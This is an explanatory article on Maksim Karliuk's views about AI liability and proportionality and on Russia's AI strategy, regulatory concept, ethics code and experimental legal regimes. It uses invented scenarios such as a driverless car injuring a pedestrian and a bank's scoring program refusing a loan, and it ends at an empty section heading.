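# Maksim Karliuk's analysis of Russian approaches to AI regulation

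## Who is Maksim Karliuk, and how does he think about AI and the law?

Maksim Karliuk is a legal scholar who writes on international law and on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 he was a research fellow in Moscow, shortly before Russia began adopting AI policies. These came to include a national strategy (2019), a regulatory concept (2020), a scheme for temporary legal experiments and a voluntary ethics code (2021). Much of this policy is non-binding guidance. Karliuk had already considered two questions that help determine whether a country should start this way: who should pay when a machine causes harm that nobody foresaw, and whether strict rules would discourage people from building such machines at all.

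Soft law consists of strategies, codes and recommendations that guide conduct but cannot be enforced in court. One example is the Russian *Code of Ethics* (2021), a set of recommendations for civilian AI. Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations backed by sanctions or liability. Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code is hard law because someone injured by another person's dangerous activity can sue under it for compensation.

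### Career and writings

Karliuk trained in European law. According to Atlas Corps, a fellowship programme that placed him at the Cato Institute in Washington, he took a master's degree at the College of Europe in Bruges and was finishing a doctorate at Ghent University while he worked at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development. The institute is part of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, and his research there covered AI regulation and regional integration. In 2018 the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow, published an article he wrote alone on AI, ethics and liability. It also published *International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Scheftelowitsch, Karliuk and colleagues, 2018), a working paper he wrote with several technologists.

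He later worked for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. FARI, a Brussels AI institute, invited him to speak, and Sockheng Thai, writing for the institute, introduced him as a programme specialist in social and human sciences at UNESCO in Paris and a member of a European Commission expert group on AI and data in education.

His book, *The Emerging Autonomous Legal Order of the Eurasian Economic Union* (2023), is about an organisation whose current members are Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Its thesis, as Karliuk (2023) put it in *Fragile Autonomy*, is that the Union has begun to build its own, fragile legal order. The member states have given up the power to make binding decisions in certain fields, and some Union rules take effect directly and prevail over national law. But the independence of the Union's officials and judges is in doubt,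 and there is no workable mechanism to make the member states interpret the law in the same way. He also traces how Russia went from one of the most accommodating attitudes to international law to one of the most restrictive. This work is not about AI, but it shows that Karliuk looks beyond the text of a rule to the institution that has to apply it, which is useful to keep in mind when the rules are voluntary.

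Karliuk sets out his thinking on AI and the law in two texts, the 2018 liability article and a 2023 commentary on the principle of proportionality. The article predates Russia's AI policy. It surveys South Korea, France and the European Union, and covers Russia mainly through the Civil Code. The commentary cites none of the Russian measures. Applying his criteria to the strategy, the concept or the code therefore extends his reasoning, and the resulting conclusions should not be attributed to him.

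### Liability for acts that nobody could predict

The 2018 article opens with the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people on to one. Karliuk uses it to introduce the case of a self-driving car that can no longer avoid an accident. Representatives of Mercedes had said that their cars would put passengers' lives first. The German transport ministry replied that choosing victims by set criteria would be illegal and that the manufacturer would be responsible for any injury or death. Karliuk then speculates that nothing would stop China from passing a law that makes cars sacrifice citizens with low social-credit ratings. This example illustrates his view that legal rules for AI grow out of what a society already values, though it is weak evidence about Chinese policy because the law is imaginary.

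Karliuk's main question is who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. Suppose a self-driving car is taking its owner to work in Moscow when a van blocks the lane. The car swerves on to the pavement and injures a pedestrian. The owner never touched the controls, and the engineers didn't program the swerve, which the car learned from traffic after it left the factory.

The details are invented, but the accident has both features that trouble Karliuk. A system that learns from the outside world can act in ways its creators could not have predicted, and modern law relies heavily on predictability. It can also operate independently of its creators and operators, which makes it harder to say who caused the harm. The engineers can argue that they could not have foreseen the swerve, and the owner can argue that she did not control it, so the injured pedestrian has no obvious person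 to sue.

Karliuk sees a problem with the easiest course, which is to leave the law alone and treat the car as property, because AI systems can act against the will of their creators and owners. Under that approach, the pedestrian would hold the owner responsible, as he would if her trailer had rolled into him. But the trailer probably rolled because somebody forgot to chock the wheels, and the car may have hit him without anyone making a mistake like that.

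Animals are also property, and they move by themselves, which is why the Russian legal writers Arkhipov and Naumov had discussed borrowing the law on them. Article 137 of the Civil Code applies the general rules of ownership to animals, and Article 1064 requires whoever harms a person or property to compensate the harm in full. On this analogy, the pedestrian's claim would resemble a claim by someone bitten by the owner's dog. Karliuk accepts the idea only within limits. Criminal law does not permit reasoning by analogy, so if the pedestrian died, a prosecutor could not base a charge on the car's similarity to a dog. The rules are also meant for household pets, which we can reasonably expect to do no harm in normal circumstances, and it would be bold to say the same of a car that keeps learning in traffic.

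Elsewhere, people have called for applying the stricter rules for wild animals to AI. This would require deciding which AI systems resemble dogs and which resemble tigers, and Karliuk does not see how to draw that line given how these systems learn and act. He adds that strict rules could slow the technology's arrival because creators would face unexpected liability.

He gives more attention to the analogy with legal entities. A company is an artificial construct, and some legal systems hold it liable without first deciding whether it has free will or intentions. Legal personality has also been extended beyond companies. A New Zealand law of 2017 made the Whanganui River a legal entity, and in 2000 India's Supreme Court recognised the Guru Granth Sahib, the sacred text of the Sikhs, as one. These precedents suggest that a car could owe damages, but Karliuk objects that a company's acts always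 go back to some person or group, even where nobody can establish exactly who they are. Criminal liability is narrower still, because a court must identify the individual who broke the law on the company's behalf, and he notes that Russia had no corporate criminal liability at all. But investigators might trace the swerve back through the car's software and find no individual whose act it was.

The remaining option is to treat AI as a "source of increased danger" under Article 1079 of the Civil Code, which covers activities that endanger others, such as using vehicles and machinery. Whoever carries out the activity must pay for the harm without proof of fault, unless force majeure or the victim's own intent caused it. Karliuk objects that someone must first decide which AI systems belong in the category, and he compares this to the difficulty of classifying pets and wild animals.

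The objection is strong against AI in general but weak against the car, because the article already covers vehicles, so the pedestrian would not need to show that anybody had made a mistake. Harder cases include those where much the same image-recognition software steers a car in one product and sorts parcels in another. Even with the car, a court might have to decide whether the dangerous activity belonged to the owner, who was sitting in the car, or to the company that trained the software and updates it.

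If no analogy fits cleanly, the car itself might be liable. Citing the legal theorist Hage, Karliuk relays the argument that there is no fundamental reason why autonomous systems should not be held legally responsible for their actions, and he does not dispute it. Such liability would not require finding a will or an intention in the car, just as it does not in a company. He leaves open whether it is necessary or desirable, at least at the present stage. He thinks making programmers or users liable might work better but could slow innovation. He ends with a warning from 17th-century Russia, where the authorities exiled goats to Siberia for their actions, and a call for a balance, which depends on what people want from AI.

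Much of Karliuk's argument depends on the claim about innovation, which he supports with a mechanism but no data. The mechanism is also narrower than the claim, because he worries about *unexpected* liability. A rule that a manufacturer knows in advance and can insure against may be expensive without being unexpected. His own article describes such a design. The European Parliament's resolution on civil law rules for robotics, itself soft law, suggested either strict liability or liability for the person who was in a position to minimise the risk. Liability would vary with the robot's autonomy and the instructions it had received, and compulsory insurance and a compensation fund could back this up. An insurer or the fund could then pay the pedestrian. Whether the car is a legal person would matter much less to the pedestrian, though it might still matter to an insurer trying to recover the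 money.

### Proportionality when principles conflict

The same resolution proposed an ethical code for robotics engineers. Under this code, robots should act in people's best interests and not harm them, people should deal with robots voluntarily, and the benefits should be fairly distributed. In 2018 Karliuk listed these principles without discussing what happens when they conflict, as when a self-driving car can protect its passenger only by hitting someone else. By 2023, his work focused on conflicts between principles.

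Karliuk's *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023), a commentary in the journal *AI and Ethics*, concerns the many sets of ethical principles for AI that companies, governments and international bodies had produced. These sets overlap substantially, as Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues observed in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, and there is wide agreement that AI should serve the common good. But an engineer cannot tell from this agreement which principle should give way when two conflict, and Karliuk finds the frameworks uncertain on this point. He adds that the AI methods now dominant have side effects on others, particularly through the environment, which debates over principles can overlook.

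His proposed remedy is proportionality, the principle that a measure, or a use of AI, should go no further than its legitimate aim requires. *Normative Criteria and Their Inclusion in a Regulatory Framework*, a work on the regulation of genome-edited plants, gives the usual legal version in four parts. A measure must have a legitimate objective, be suitable for achieving it, restrict no more than necessary, and not be excessive once competing interests are weighed. Karliuk's framework has three tests, which he calls necessity, desirability and suitability. The use of a particular AI method must meet these tests to be justified, and he suggests that they could also apply to the decision to use AI for a given purpose at all. He says expressly that he is not interpreting the similarly named principle in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

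His earlier article describes an algorithm to which the tests can be applied. By Karliuk's account, an American defendant received a long prison sentence partly because the algorithm had predicted that he was likely to reoffend. The defendant's appeal failed because the criteria behind the prediction were a trade secret. Public safety seems to conflict with openness and fairness here. Karliuk also warns in the same passage that algorithms can absorb society's prejudices.

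In the ordinary legal sense, which may differ in some respects from Karliuk's, suitability would require evidence, beyond a plausible sales pitch, that the program predicts reoffending. A program could fail this test. Karliuk cites a magazine report on AI's failure to predict how children's lives turn out, even with a great deal of data.

To apply the necessity test, the court would have to ask whether something less intrusive could do the job. If a published checklist of a few factors predicted reoffending about as well as the secret program, the program would fail the test, and the court could have both safety and openness. Karliuk argues that in at least some scenarios the tensions between principles are false dichotomies of this kind. The same reasoning applies to energy use. He cites research on learning from very few examples and on training with low-precision arithmetic. If a method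 that uses less energy is good enough, it is hard to call a wasteful one necessary.

Desirability has no exact counterpart in the standard legal formula. It is probably closest to the final weighing of interests, and it would fit Karliuk's stated aim of taking society's other priorities into account. Even if the secret program outperformed every open alternative, a court could still refuse it because defendants cannot contest criteria they cannot see. The court would also have to consider whether any AI should have a part in sentencing.

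The approach is weakest at the weighing stage. The tests put the questions in a sensible order and rule out some bad answers early, but they don't determine how much openness is worth how much safety. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) raises this difficulty about ethical principles generally, noting that developers who face the same conflict may make different trade-offs. It also lists proportionality as one of the principles rather than as a rule for settling conflicts between them. In constitutional law the problem is tolerable because a judge does the weighing, gives reasons and can usually be overruled. A company that runs the tests on its own product under a voluntary code has an interest in the result and no judge to review its decision.

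Karliuk applies his tests to the use of AI. Lawyers more often apply proportionality to governments, and used that way it is relevant to the choice between soft law and hard law. A rule that imposed strict liability for every AI system would have difficulty passing the necessity test, because it would cover the parcel sorter as well as the car. A voluntary code meant to protect people from harm would have difficulty passing the suitability test as long as the pedestrian had nobody to sue.

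## What did Russia's strategy, regulatory concept and ethics code set out?

Russia's early AI policy is based on three documents. The national strategy and the regulatory concept instruct officials, while the ethics code makes recommendations to organisations that choose to sign it. None of them gives a person harmed by an AI system a new right to compensation. Karliuk's two texts on AI and the law do not discuss any of these documents.

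A bank's credit-scoring program can illustrate what the documents require. Suppose a hospital cleaner in Kazan applies for a loan in her bank's app. She has never missed a payment, but she is refused within seconds, without anyone at the bank looking at her application. The program was trained on the bank's past loans and gave her a lower score because borrowers from her district used to default more often.

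### The national strategy

President Vladimir Putin approved the *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Decree 490 on 10 October 2019. The decree required the government to set up a federal AI project, include money for the strategy in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030 and report to the president every year. State-owned companies also have to base their AI plans on the strategy, but private companies such as banks do not. The strategy contains no penalties. A ministry that ignores it may have to explain itself to the president, but an individual could not sue over it.

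Officials carrying out the strategy must observe seven principles:

- protection of human rights, including the right to work
- security, which rules out using AI to harm people intentionally and requires efforts to reduce other risks
- transparency about how AI systems reach their results
- technological sovereignty, mainly through the use of Russian technology
- close ties between research and industry
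- thrift, in the sense of using existing policy measures first
- competition between Russian organisations

About half of this list is industrial policy. Transparency would help the cleaner most, because it includes users' access to information about the algorithms in a product, but she has no procedure for demanding it. The drafters also had a commercial reason to care about transparency, since they observed that people distrust neural networks whose results are hard to interpret and that this distrust could hold the technology back.

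The chapter on regulation begins with a warning that excessive rules might significantly slow the development and adoption of AI. It makes public safety a goal but contains no warning about rules that are too weak. The government was to make data easier to obtain, simplify testing, remove export barriers, develop standards and write ethical rules. It was also to let AI systems make some decisions by themselves, except those that might infringe people's rights and legitimate interests. It is unclear whether this exception covers refusing someone a loan. The necessary legal conditions were due by 2024 and a "flexible" system of regulation by 2030.

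The president is supposed to amend the strategy every three years, based on proposals that the government prepares with an association of AI businesses and scientific organisations. The first revision was therefore due in 2022 but came in 2024. It placed more emphasis on technological sovereignty and on "trusted" AI models that can resist outside influence.

Lawyers disagree about how much the strategy matters in practice. Law.asia's *Development of AI regulations in Russia* treats both the strategy and the regulatory concept as only statements of strategic goals. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) argue in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* that the state officially recognises the technologies named in the strategy, which can help their developers qualify for public support and tax preferences. These views are compatible, because a strategy can help developers get funding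 without giving their customers any rights.

### The regulatory concept

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved the Russian government's *Concept for the Development of Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Technologies* (2020) on 19 August 2020, by Order 2129-r. It set the direction of lawmaking until 2024. Federal executive bodies and Roscosmos, the state space corporation, had to follow it when they made policy and drafted rules. A bank using credit scoring, for example, did not have to follow it. Like the strategy, the concept has no penalties.

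The government made stimulating AI the main purpose of regulation for this period. It wanted more self-regulation and more ethics codes, and it said that the use of AI should never in itself be a reason for restrictions. It also set out some basic ethical norms. Human welfare should come before other aims, AI systems should not harm people on their own initiative, and people should keep control as far as a system's autonomy allows. Developers should build systems that comply with the law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate people unlawfully.

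The concept is inconsistent about when the state may restrict AI. In the list of principles, the government allows restrictions where there is an objectively high risk to the people involved, to human rights or to the interests of society and the state. A later passage allows them only where there is a high risk to life and health, or a threat to defence and state security. If the bank's program discriminates, the cleaner's refused loan might meet the broader test but is very unlikely to meet the narrower one.

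Finance has its own section, which makes new rules for the bank even less likely. Ministries should add restrictions only after fully assessing their effects, including through trials under experimental legal regimes, which are temporary special rules for approved participants. Where possible, they should rely on standards written by industry bodies. The central bank still tends to favour limited regulation. In May 2026 its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, called overregulation the main risk in AI, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026).

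Much of the concept is a list of places where existing law gets in the way of AI:

- **Medicine:** It was unclear who was liable when AI contributed to a patient's injury, or whether a medical chatbot needed registration as a medical device. Registration was slow, and developers had trouble getting medical data.
- **Transport:** The law generally prohibited or severely limited vehicles operating without a human. There was no procedure for admitting the most automated cars to public roads.
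- **Public administration:** Officials did not know when they could use AI for decisions with legal consequences, and people needed a way to have such decisions reviewed.
- **Intellectual property:** The law did not protect works that an AI system produced without a creative human contribution.

Most of these are problems for developers, but the gap in medical liability is also a problem for patients.

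The government thought the technology was not yet advanced enough to require radical changes to liability rules in general. It asked for more work on who should be responsible for highly autonomous systems, liability without fault, and insurance and compensation funds. This is close to the European Parliament's design that Karliuk had described two years earlier. The main difference is that the Russian government put off the details, leaving insurance rules until the wider legal and technical framework existed.

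That delay is hard to reconcile with the government's own view that the lack of specific rules made AI insurance impossible or unreasonably expensive and so held back adoption. If that view was right, a clear liability rule would have helped the industry as well as the people it might injure.

The concept was meant to lead to new legislation by 2024. In August 2025, PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025) reported that the digital ministry had drafted a successor, which again set out principles but proposed no specific laws. According to www1.ru, the ministry wrote it with the AI Alliance, an association of large companies, and experts were still discussing it before it went to other ministries. Its principles include human autonomy, technological sovereignty, a ban on causing harm and a new aim of preventing the "anthropomorphisation"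 of technology, or treating machines as if they were people.

In July 2026, the president signed a binding law on large foundation models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) describes these as programs with at least one billion parameters. Most credit-scoring programs are far smaller. The law firm Pepeliaev Group (2026) pointed out that the initial version covered liability in detail but the final one does not. The law therefore did not settle who should be liable, a question the concept had marked for further work in 2020.

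### The ethics code

The AI Alliance prepared the ethics code with the government's Analytical Centre and the Ministry of Economic Development. The first organisations, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, signed it on 26 October 2021 at a Moscow conference that the government partly sponsored, according to CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021).

The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* covers only civilian AI, and only ethical matters that legislation and technical regulations do not yet cover. It applies to "AI actors", a term that includes developers, data providers, operators, customers and the people who write regulations. Under the code, they should put human interests first, act responsibly, keep humans answerable for what AI does, use AI where it benefits people, put the technology's development above competition, and be truthful about its capabilities and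 risks.

The wording of the duties varies. Signatories "must" obey the law, including the law on personal data, which already binds them. They "should" provide human supervision. In many other cases they are only "encouraged" to act, for example to assess risks or to tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

To join the code, an organisation applies to the commission that implements it. The commission considers the application and keeps a public register. New signatories should, if possible, appoint an AI ethics officer within two months. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* presents these officers as a distinctive feature of the Russian model. The AI Alliance runs the commission's secretariat. The commission's chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, and its other members come from universities, the legal profession, the government's Analytical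 Centre and technology companies such as Yandex.

Buryaga and colleagues counted 335 businesses, 21 government agencies and 50 international parties among the signatories of the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* in April 2025. A year later, the code's website listed 1,294 signatories. Much of the growth came from mass signings, including one at a technology congress where 423 organisations joined. These numbers show that the code is popular and easy to join, but they are poor evidence that signatories behave differently.

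If the cleaner's bank has signed the code, it should have an ethics officer and check that its algorithm and data do not involve intentional discrimination. The program's bias against her district is an unintended result of old data, so this check could miss it. The code also encourages the bank to use methods that detect discrimination based on social and economic status, which might catch the problem. But the code makes an exception for rules that treat groups of users differently if the signatory declares them openly. A bank could perhaps use this exception by announcing that it takes applicants' districts into account.

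The bank should also let a person cancel the program's decision "where reasonably applicable". It is encouraged to tell the cleaner she is dealing with AI, since a loan probably counts as a critical area of her life. A human or a legal entity must always be responsible for the consequences. This principle would stop the bank from blaming the software, but it doesn't specify what the cleaner can claim or from whom.

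She could complain through the website of the commission, which promises a review and a reply. One of the commission's working groups also assesses whether signatories comply. But the code gives the commission no power to fine the bank, make it reconsider or award her money, and includes no procedure for expelling a signatory. The bank has one material incentive to comply, because the authorities may consider compliance when they give out support, but they don't have to, and a large bank may not need their help.

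The cleaner would do better to rely on binding law. Article 16 of Russia's Personal Data Law gives people a right to object to purely automated decisions that affect their rights, and generally prohibits such decisions unless the person has consented in writing or a federal law allows them. But the bank may well have obtained her consent when she applied, and a successful objection would not necessarily get her the loan. A claim for damages would be harder, since a bank is generally free to refuse to lend.

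### The criticism: a gift to industry

The most detailed criticism of this system comes from Papyshev and Yarime (2022), in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*. They interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia about how the system came about, and concluded that large technology companies had strongly influenced it. These companies saw a chance to escape oversight and got concrete regulatory measures removed from the policy, which left unenforceable principles for the industry to apply to itself.

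Papyshev and Yarime call the result a "regulatory gift", meaning that a government deliberately spares an industry from rules because it thinks the public will benefit. This differs from the usual idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests at the public's expense. By their account, Russian officials believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would be good for the public, and they also wanted to protect the domestic technology sector from sanctions. In the cleaner's case, the bank saves the cost of an enforceable duty to explain its refusals, and the government hopes to get a stronger Russian AI industry in return. If the industry doesn't get stronger, customers like her still bear much of the harm.

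Such a gift can also encourage ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical commitments to look responsible without changing what it does. For example, the bank could advertise its signature and leave the program as it was.

Interviews are a good way to find out why people chose a policy, especially when the interviewees include those who made it. They are less reliable for judging how much influence each side had, because company representatives may exaggerate their importance and officials may describe a concession as something they had planned. They also cannot establish that customers ended up worse off than they would have under binding rules.

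The documents support part of the account. The strategy gives a business association a role in its own revision, and the concept calls for developers to take an active part in drafting legislation. The AI Alliance helped to write the ethics code and now runs the secretariat of the commission that applies it. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026) reported that the digital ministry had also partly accepted companies' proposals on the 2026 bill. This shows that the industry had access, but most governments consult the companies they plan to regulate. The evidence on which measures the companies managed to remove comes mostly from the interviews.

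*The challenges of industry self-regulation of AI in emerging economies* (2023), a book chapter based on fieldwork in Russia in 2021–2022, gives further reasons why self-regulation may work badly there. Officials lack technical expertise, civil liberties are weak, companies have little motivation to develop AI ethically, and the state and the private sector are closely entangled. For example, the state owns a majority of Sberbank, so officials who are lenient with the bank are also being lenient with a state asset.

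### The defence: a sensible first step

Buryaga and colleagues, who work at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, defend the soft approach. Their explanation for the policy differs from that of Papyshev and Yarime, whose findings they do not discuss. AI is changing quickly, and they agree with other Russian scholars that lawmakers cannot design rules for things they do not fully understand. Premature rules could block useful technology. Soft law lets the government indicate a direction, which organisations can turn into internal rules and terms for dealing with business partners. Lawmakers can make the principles binding later, once they know more.

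They also point out that most countries had no special AI legislation in 2025 and relied on strategies and ethical guidance. This makes Russia's choice look less like a favour to particular companies. But industry may have put similar pressure on governments elsewhere, and the fact that many countries take an approach doesn't show that it protects people.

Their argument that lawmakers don't yet understand AI well enough is better, though it applies to some rules more than others. A law that required banks to use a certain kind of model could soon be obsolete. But lawmakers don't need to understand a scoring program to require that a person reconsider its refusals or that the bank pay for certain kinds of harm. Article 16 of the Personal Data Law already regulates automated decisions without specifying how the software should work. The unpredictability that troubles Karliuk could even be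 a reason to settle liability early, though he does not draw that conclusion.

Buryaga and colleagues recommend regulating in stages, so their defence of starting with soft law is compatible with stricter rules later. They describe a draft law under discussion in 2025 that would have covered liability and required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance. Lawmakers have since dropped the detailed provisions, which makes the defence of soft law harder to apply to liability. The article also gives no test for deciding when the soft stage has lasted long enough.

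It also leaves open who should check the companies in the meantime. The article describes the commission as monitoring compliance with the code, but does not address whether a body chaired by a Sberbank manager can judge Sberbank impartially. The 2023 chapter recommends a better balance among interests and more outside checks on the regulatory process. For the ethics code, that could mean giving consumer organisations seats on the commission and publishing its findings about named signatories. The cleaner could then at least find out whether other customers had complained about the same bank.

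## How do Russia's experimental legal regimes work?

An experimental legal regime is Russia's form of regulatory sandbox, in which approved participants test a technology under temporary special rules. These regimes rest on binding federal statutes, unlike the strategy, the concept and the ethics code, which are soft law. A participant that breaks the special rules can be expelled, and a person injured in a test can sue.

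Like the soft law, the regimes are meant to delay general rules until officials have seen the technology in use. Parliament passed two statutes for this purpose in 2020, one for AI in Moscow and one for digital innovation across the country.

### Moscow's regime

Two members of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, proposed the Moscow regime in February 2020. Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020) reported that they wanted it to last five years. Law 123-FZ of 24 April 2020 brought it into force on 1 July. Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020) gives its end date as 1 July 2025. Khayryuzov's *Russia* gives 31 December 2023, but the 2025 date matches the five years proposed in the bill.

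The law defines AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and making decisions without a preset algorithm, with results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. Read literally, this excludes programs that do far worse than a person. The exclusion matters little in a law about who may join an experiment, but in a liability law it might help a company whose product performed too poorly to count as AI.

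The bill let the Moscow government set the conditions of the experiment. Participants mainly gained access to data. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) explain in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* that participants can develop AI with depersonalised data, which is personal data without the details that directly identify someone. The law also amended the Personal Data Law. Products that proved beneficial were to become compulsory in Moscow and then spread to other regions.

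The law firm Lidings wrote in *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow* that decisions on changing the legislation would follow the experiment. *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*, an article on the Association of European Businesses' site, predicted that the changes would probably adapt existing rules to what IT companies could do and what the market needed.

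### From application to approval

Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* presents the national law as a response to problems that Moscow's law raised. Law 258-FZ of 31 July 2020 covers medicine, transport, farming, finance, distance selling, construction, public services and industry, and the government can add other fields. The procedure below follows the July 2021 version.

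A company that wants to test driverless cars, for example, must first show that existing rules make this impossible or much harder. Public bodies and sole traders can also apply, but foreign companies and Russian companies at least half owned by offshore firms can't. An applicant must not be bankrupt or have large tax debts. It submits a draft programme that lists the rules it wants lifted, the risks of the test and how it plans to reduce those risks.

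The application then goes through four stages:

1. The federal body in charge of the regimes has 15 working days to check that the application meets the formal requirements.
2. The ministry responsible for the sector, a business association and, for a test in a single region, the regional government have 25 working days to give their opinions.
3. The federal body has another 15 working days to reach its own view. If all the public bodies oppose the test, the application fails. If they all want changes, the company may revise it and apply again.
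4. The federal government has 30 working days to consider the proposal and creates the regime by resolution. If the public bodies disagree, a coordinating body first tries to settle the dispute, and the application fails if it can't.

In finance, the central bank makes the final decision. For a driverless car, the deadlines total 85 working days, or about four months, if nobody objects. The business association has a formal role in the process but cannot veto an application. Consumer groups have no equivalent role, although the federal body must publish information about each proposal online.

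The approved programme lists the rules that no longer apply to participants and the rules that replace them. It can set aside part of a federal statute only if that statute expressly allows it. Parliament therefore passed a companion law, 331-FZ, in July 2021, which amended other statutes to allow such exceptions. For example, a programme can now adjust the definitions in the road-safety law.

A regime may not restrict constitutional rights or give participants tax breaks. It should depart from the general rules as little as possible, a principle that resembles the necessity part of proportionality. A regime also may not cover activities that carry a high risk to the vital interests of people, society or the state. The law gives state secrets and critical information infrastructure as examples but doesn't define a high risk. Driverless lorries evidently fall below the threshold, even though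 the Civil Code treats vehicles as a source of increased danger.

### Supervision and expiry

A regime can last up to three years. The programme names the authorities that carry out inspections, while the federal body, the sector ministry and the business association monitor the test. Participants must answer complaints and keep a register of the people who deal with them under the regime. The federal body can expel a participant that breaks the programme's rules more than twice in a year, or commits more than one gross breach. The participant can challenge the expulsion in court. The government can end the whole regime early, for instance if the test reveals dangers that the participants cannot remove.

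A passenger who gets into the test car after the company has explained the special rules has legally agreed to them. Passers-by have not agreed, but the company must inform them too, for example with notices at the entrances to the test area, though a notice is of little use to a pedestrian who lives on the street.

At least 70 working days before a regime of more than a year expires, the participants report on their results. The federal body assesses these reports against indicators set in the programme, consults the business association and outside experts, and holds a public discussion. It then recommends whether the special rules should become general law. If the recommendation is favourable, the government either starts to change the general law or extends the regime by a year. A regime whose rules are about to become permanent can continue until the new law takes effect, but for no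 more than a year. If parliament takes longer, the participants might have to stop a test that officials consider successful.

### Driverless cars and lorries

Russia was testing automated cars before it had these regimes. A government regulation allowed trials in Moscow and Tatarstan from December 2018 and in 11 more regions from March 2020. Khayryuzov writes that each car needed a recorder whose data nobody could alter. Its owner also had to film the driver and the road, keep the video for ten years and give the police access to it.

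Those trials ended on 1 March 2022. Eight days later, the government issued the resolution for a regime under Law 258-FZ, in which Yandex tests its vehicles. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the conditions depend on the place. In parts of Moscow, a test driver must sit in the driver's or front passenger seat. At the Skolkovo innovation centre and in Innopolis, a technology town in Tatarstan, the car may be empty, but a human operator must supervise it remotely.

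A second regime, from October 2022, covers driverless lorries on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, as well as the M-12 and Moscow's Central Ring Motorway. The six participating companies include the lorry maker KAMAZ and the logistics arm of the supermarket group X5. The state road company Avtodor operates the infrastructure. A third regime covers driverless transport services in some regions.

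In mid-2025, six and a half years after the first trials, a federal law on highly automated vehicles was still only a draft. Yandex's regime was still in effect more than three years after the resolution, so the government had probably extended it. The companies could gain experience in the meantime, but they did not yet have permanent rules for running a business.

### Who pays when a test causes harm

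Suppose Yandex's test car swerves on to a pavement in Moscow and injures a pedestrian. Law 258-FZ requires whoever caused the harm to pay for it in accordance with civil law, even if the participant acted lawfully, so a permit to test gives Yandex no immunity. The pedestrian would also know whom to approach first, because the programme lists the participants.

Responsibility could be harder to establish if a driverless lorry caused harm, because the manufacturer, the software developer, the haulier and the road operator might each blame another. Law.asia explains that, under the general law, a court would decide case by case who was responsible for harm caused by AI, probably with an expert's help.

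Law 258-FZ originally let each programme set its own rules on whether participants needed liability insurance. Law 169-FZ of July 2024 made insurance compulsory and provided for a commission to investigate accidents and give an opinion on who was responsible. It also required records of the AI technologies in use and of the people answerable for harm, and took effect on 5 January 2025, according to the firm Zuykov. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), in *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence*, call compulsory insurance of this kind completely new to Russian law.

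The same amendment made it easier to join an experimental legal regime by dropping the requirement that applicants have no criminal record, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*.

Karliuk's two texts on AI and the law do not discuss the regimes, but the regimes are relevant to two of his objections to strict liability. He doubted that anyone could sort AI systems into dangerous and harmless ones. Officials don't have to do this under a regime, because they examine one project at a time. He also feared that unexpected liability would discourage developers, but a company that has to buy insurance before its test begins knows much of the cost in advance. This extension of his reasoning works only for tests, because the special rules on insurance and investigation no longer apply once a car is on general sale.

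On criminal responsibility, Solomatin (2025), in *Experimental legal regimes as a tool to counteract technology dehumanization*, cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no grounds to charge the company, but the test driver pleaded guilty and received three years' probation. A Russian court could not convict the company either, because Russia has no corporate criminal liability. The test driver in a Moscow car could be prosecuted, as the Uber driver was.

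### What the regimes have produced

Officials selected eight projects for the first regimes, including self-driving cars, cargo drones, automated hotels and contactless medical examinations, according to *Russia introduces regulatory sandboxes for digital innovation*. By 2024 there were 11 regimes for AI, all in driverless transport and healthcare, as reported in *Regulatory*, a page on Russia's national AI portal. The portal also counted 180 proposals, many of which had clearly not become regimes. These figures don't give an approval rate, because the proposals covered various fields and some may have been pending. Neznamov and colleagues put the total at 16 in 2025, most of them in transport and health.

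These figures measure activity, but neither the portal nor Neznamov and colleagues provide accident rates, complaints or the evaluations that the law requires at the end of each regime, all of which one would need to judge whether the tests were safe and useful. The three authors work for Sberbank, one of the largest companies testing driverless vehicles in Russia, so their favourable account of the system is not independent.

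It is also hard to find a rule that began in a regime and became permanent because the test went well. The best candidate is Law 233-FZ of August 2024, which gave the digital ministry the power to make organisations depersonalise personal data they hold and upload them to a state system, where approved users can work with them. The law also let the Moscow government assemble regional data sets. Moscow's regime had been testing wider access to depersonalised data, so this looks like an experiment that became national policy.

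The timing suggests otherwise. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the president had repeatedly called for such access, beginning with an instruction in December 2020, when the Moscow experiment was six months old. The experiment may have influenced the details, but he wanted the policy before there was much to learn from the experiment.

Moscow's five-year regime expired in July 2025. In an article published later that year, Neznamov and colleagues describe the regime's aims but report no final evaluation and no changes to general law resulting from one. Lidings had expected a decision on legislation to follow the experiment, but the 2024 data law came before the experiment ended.

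### Privacy and oversight

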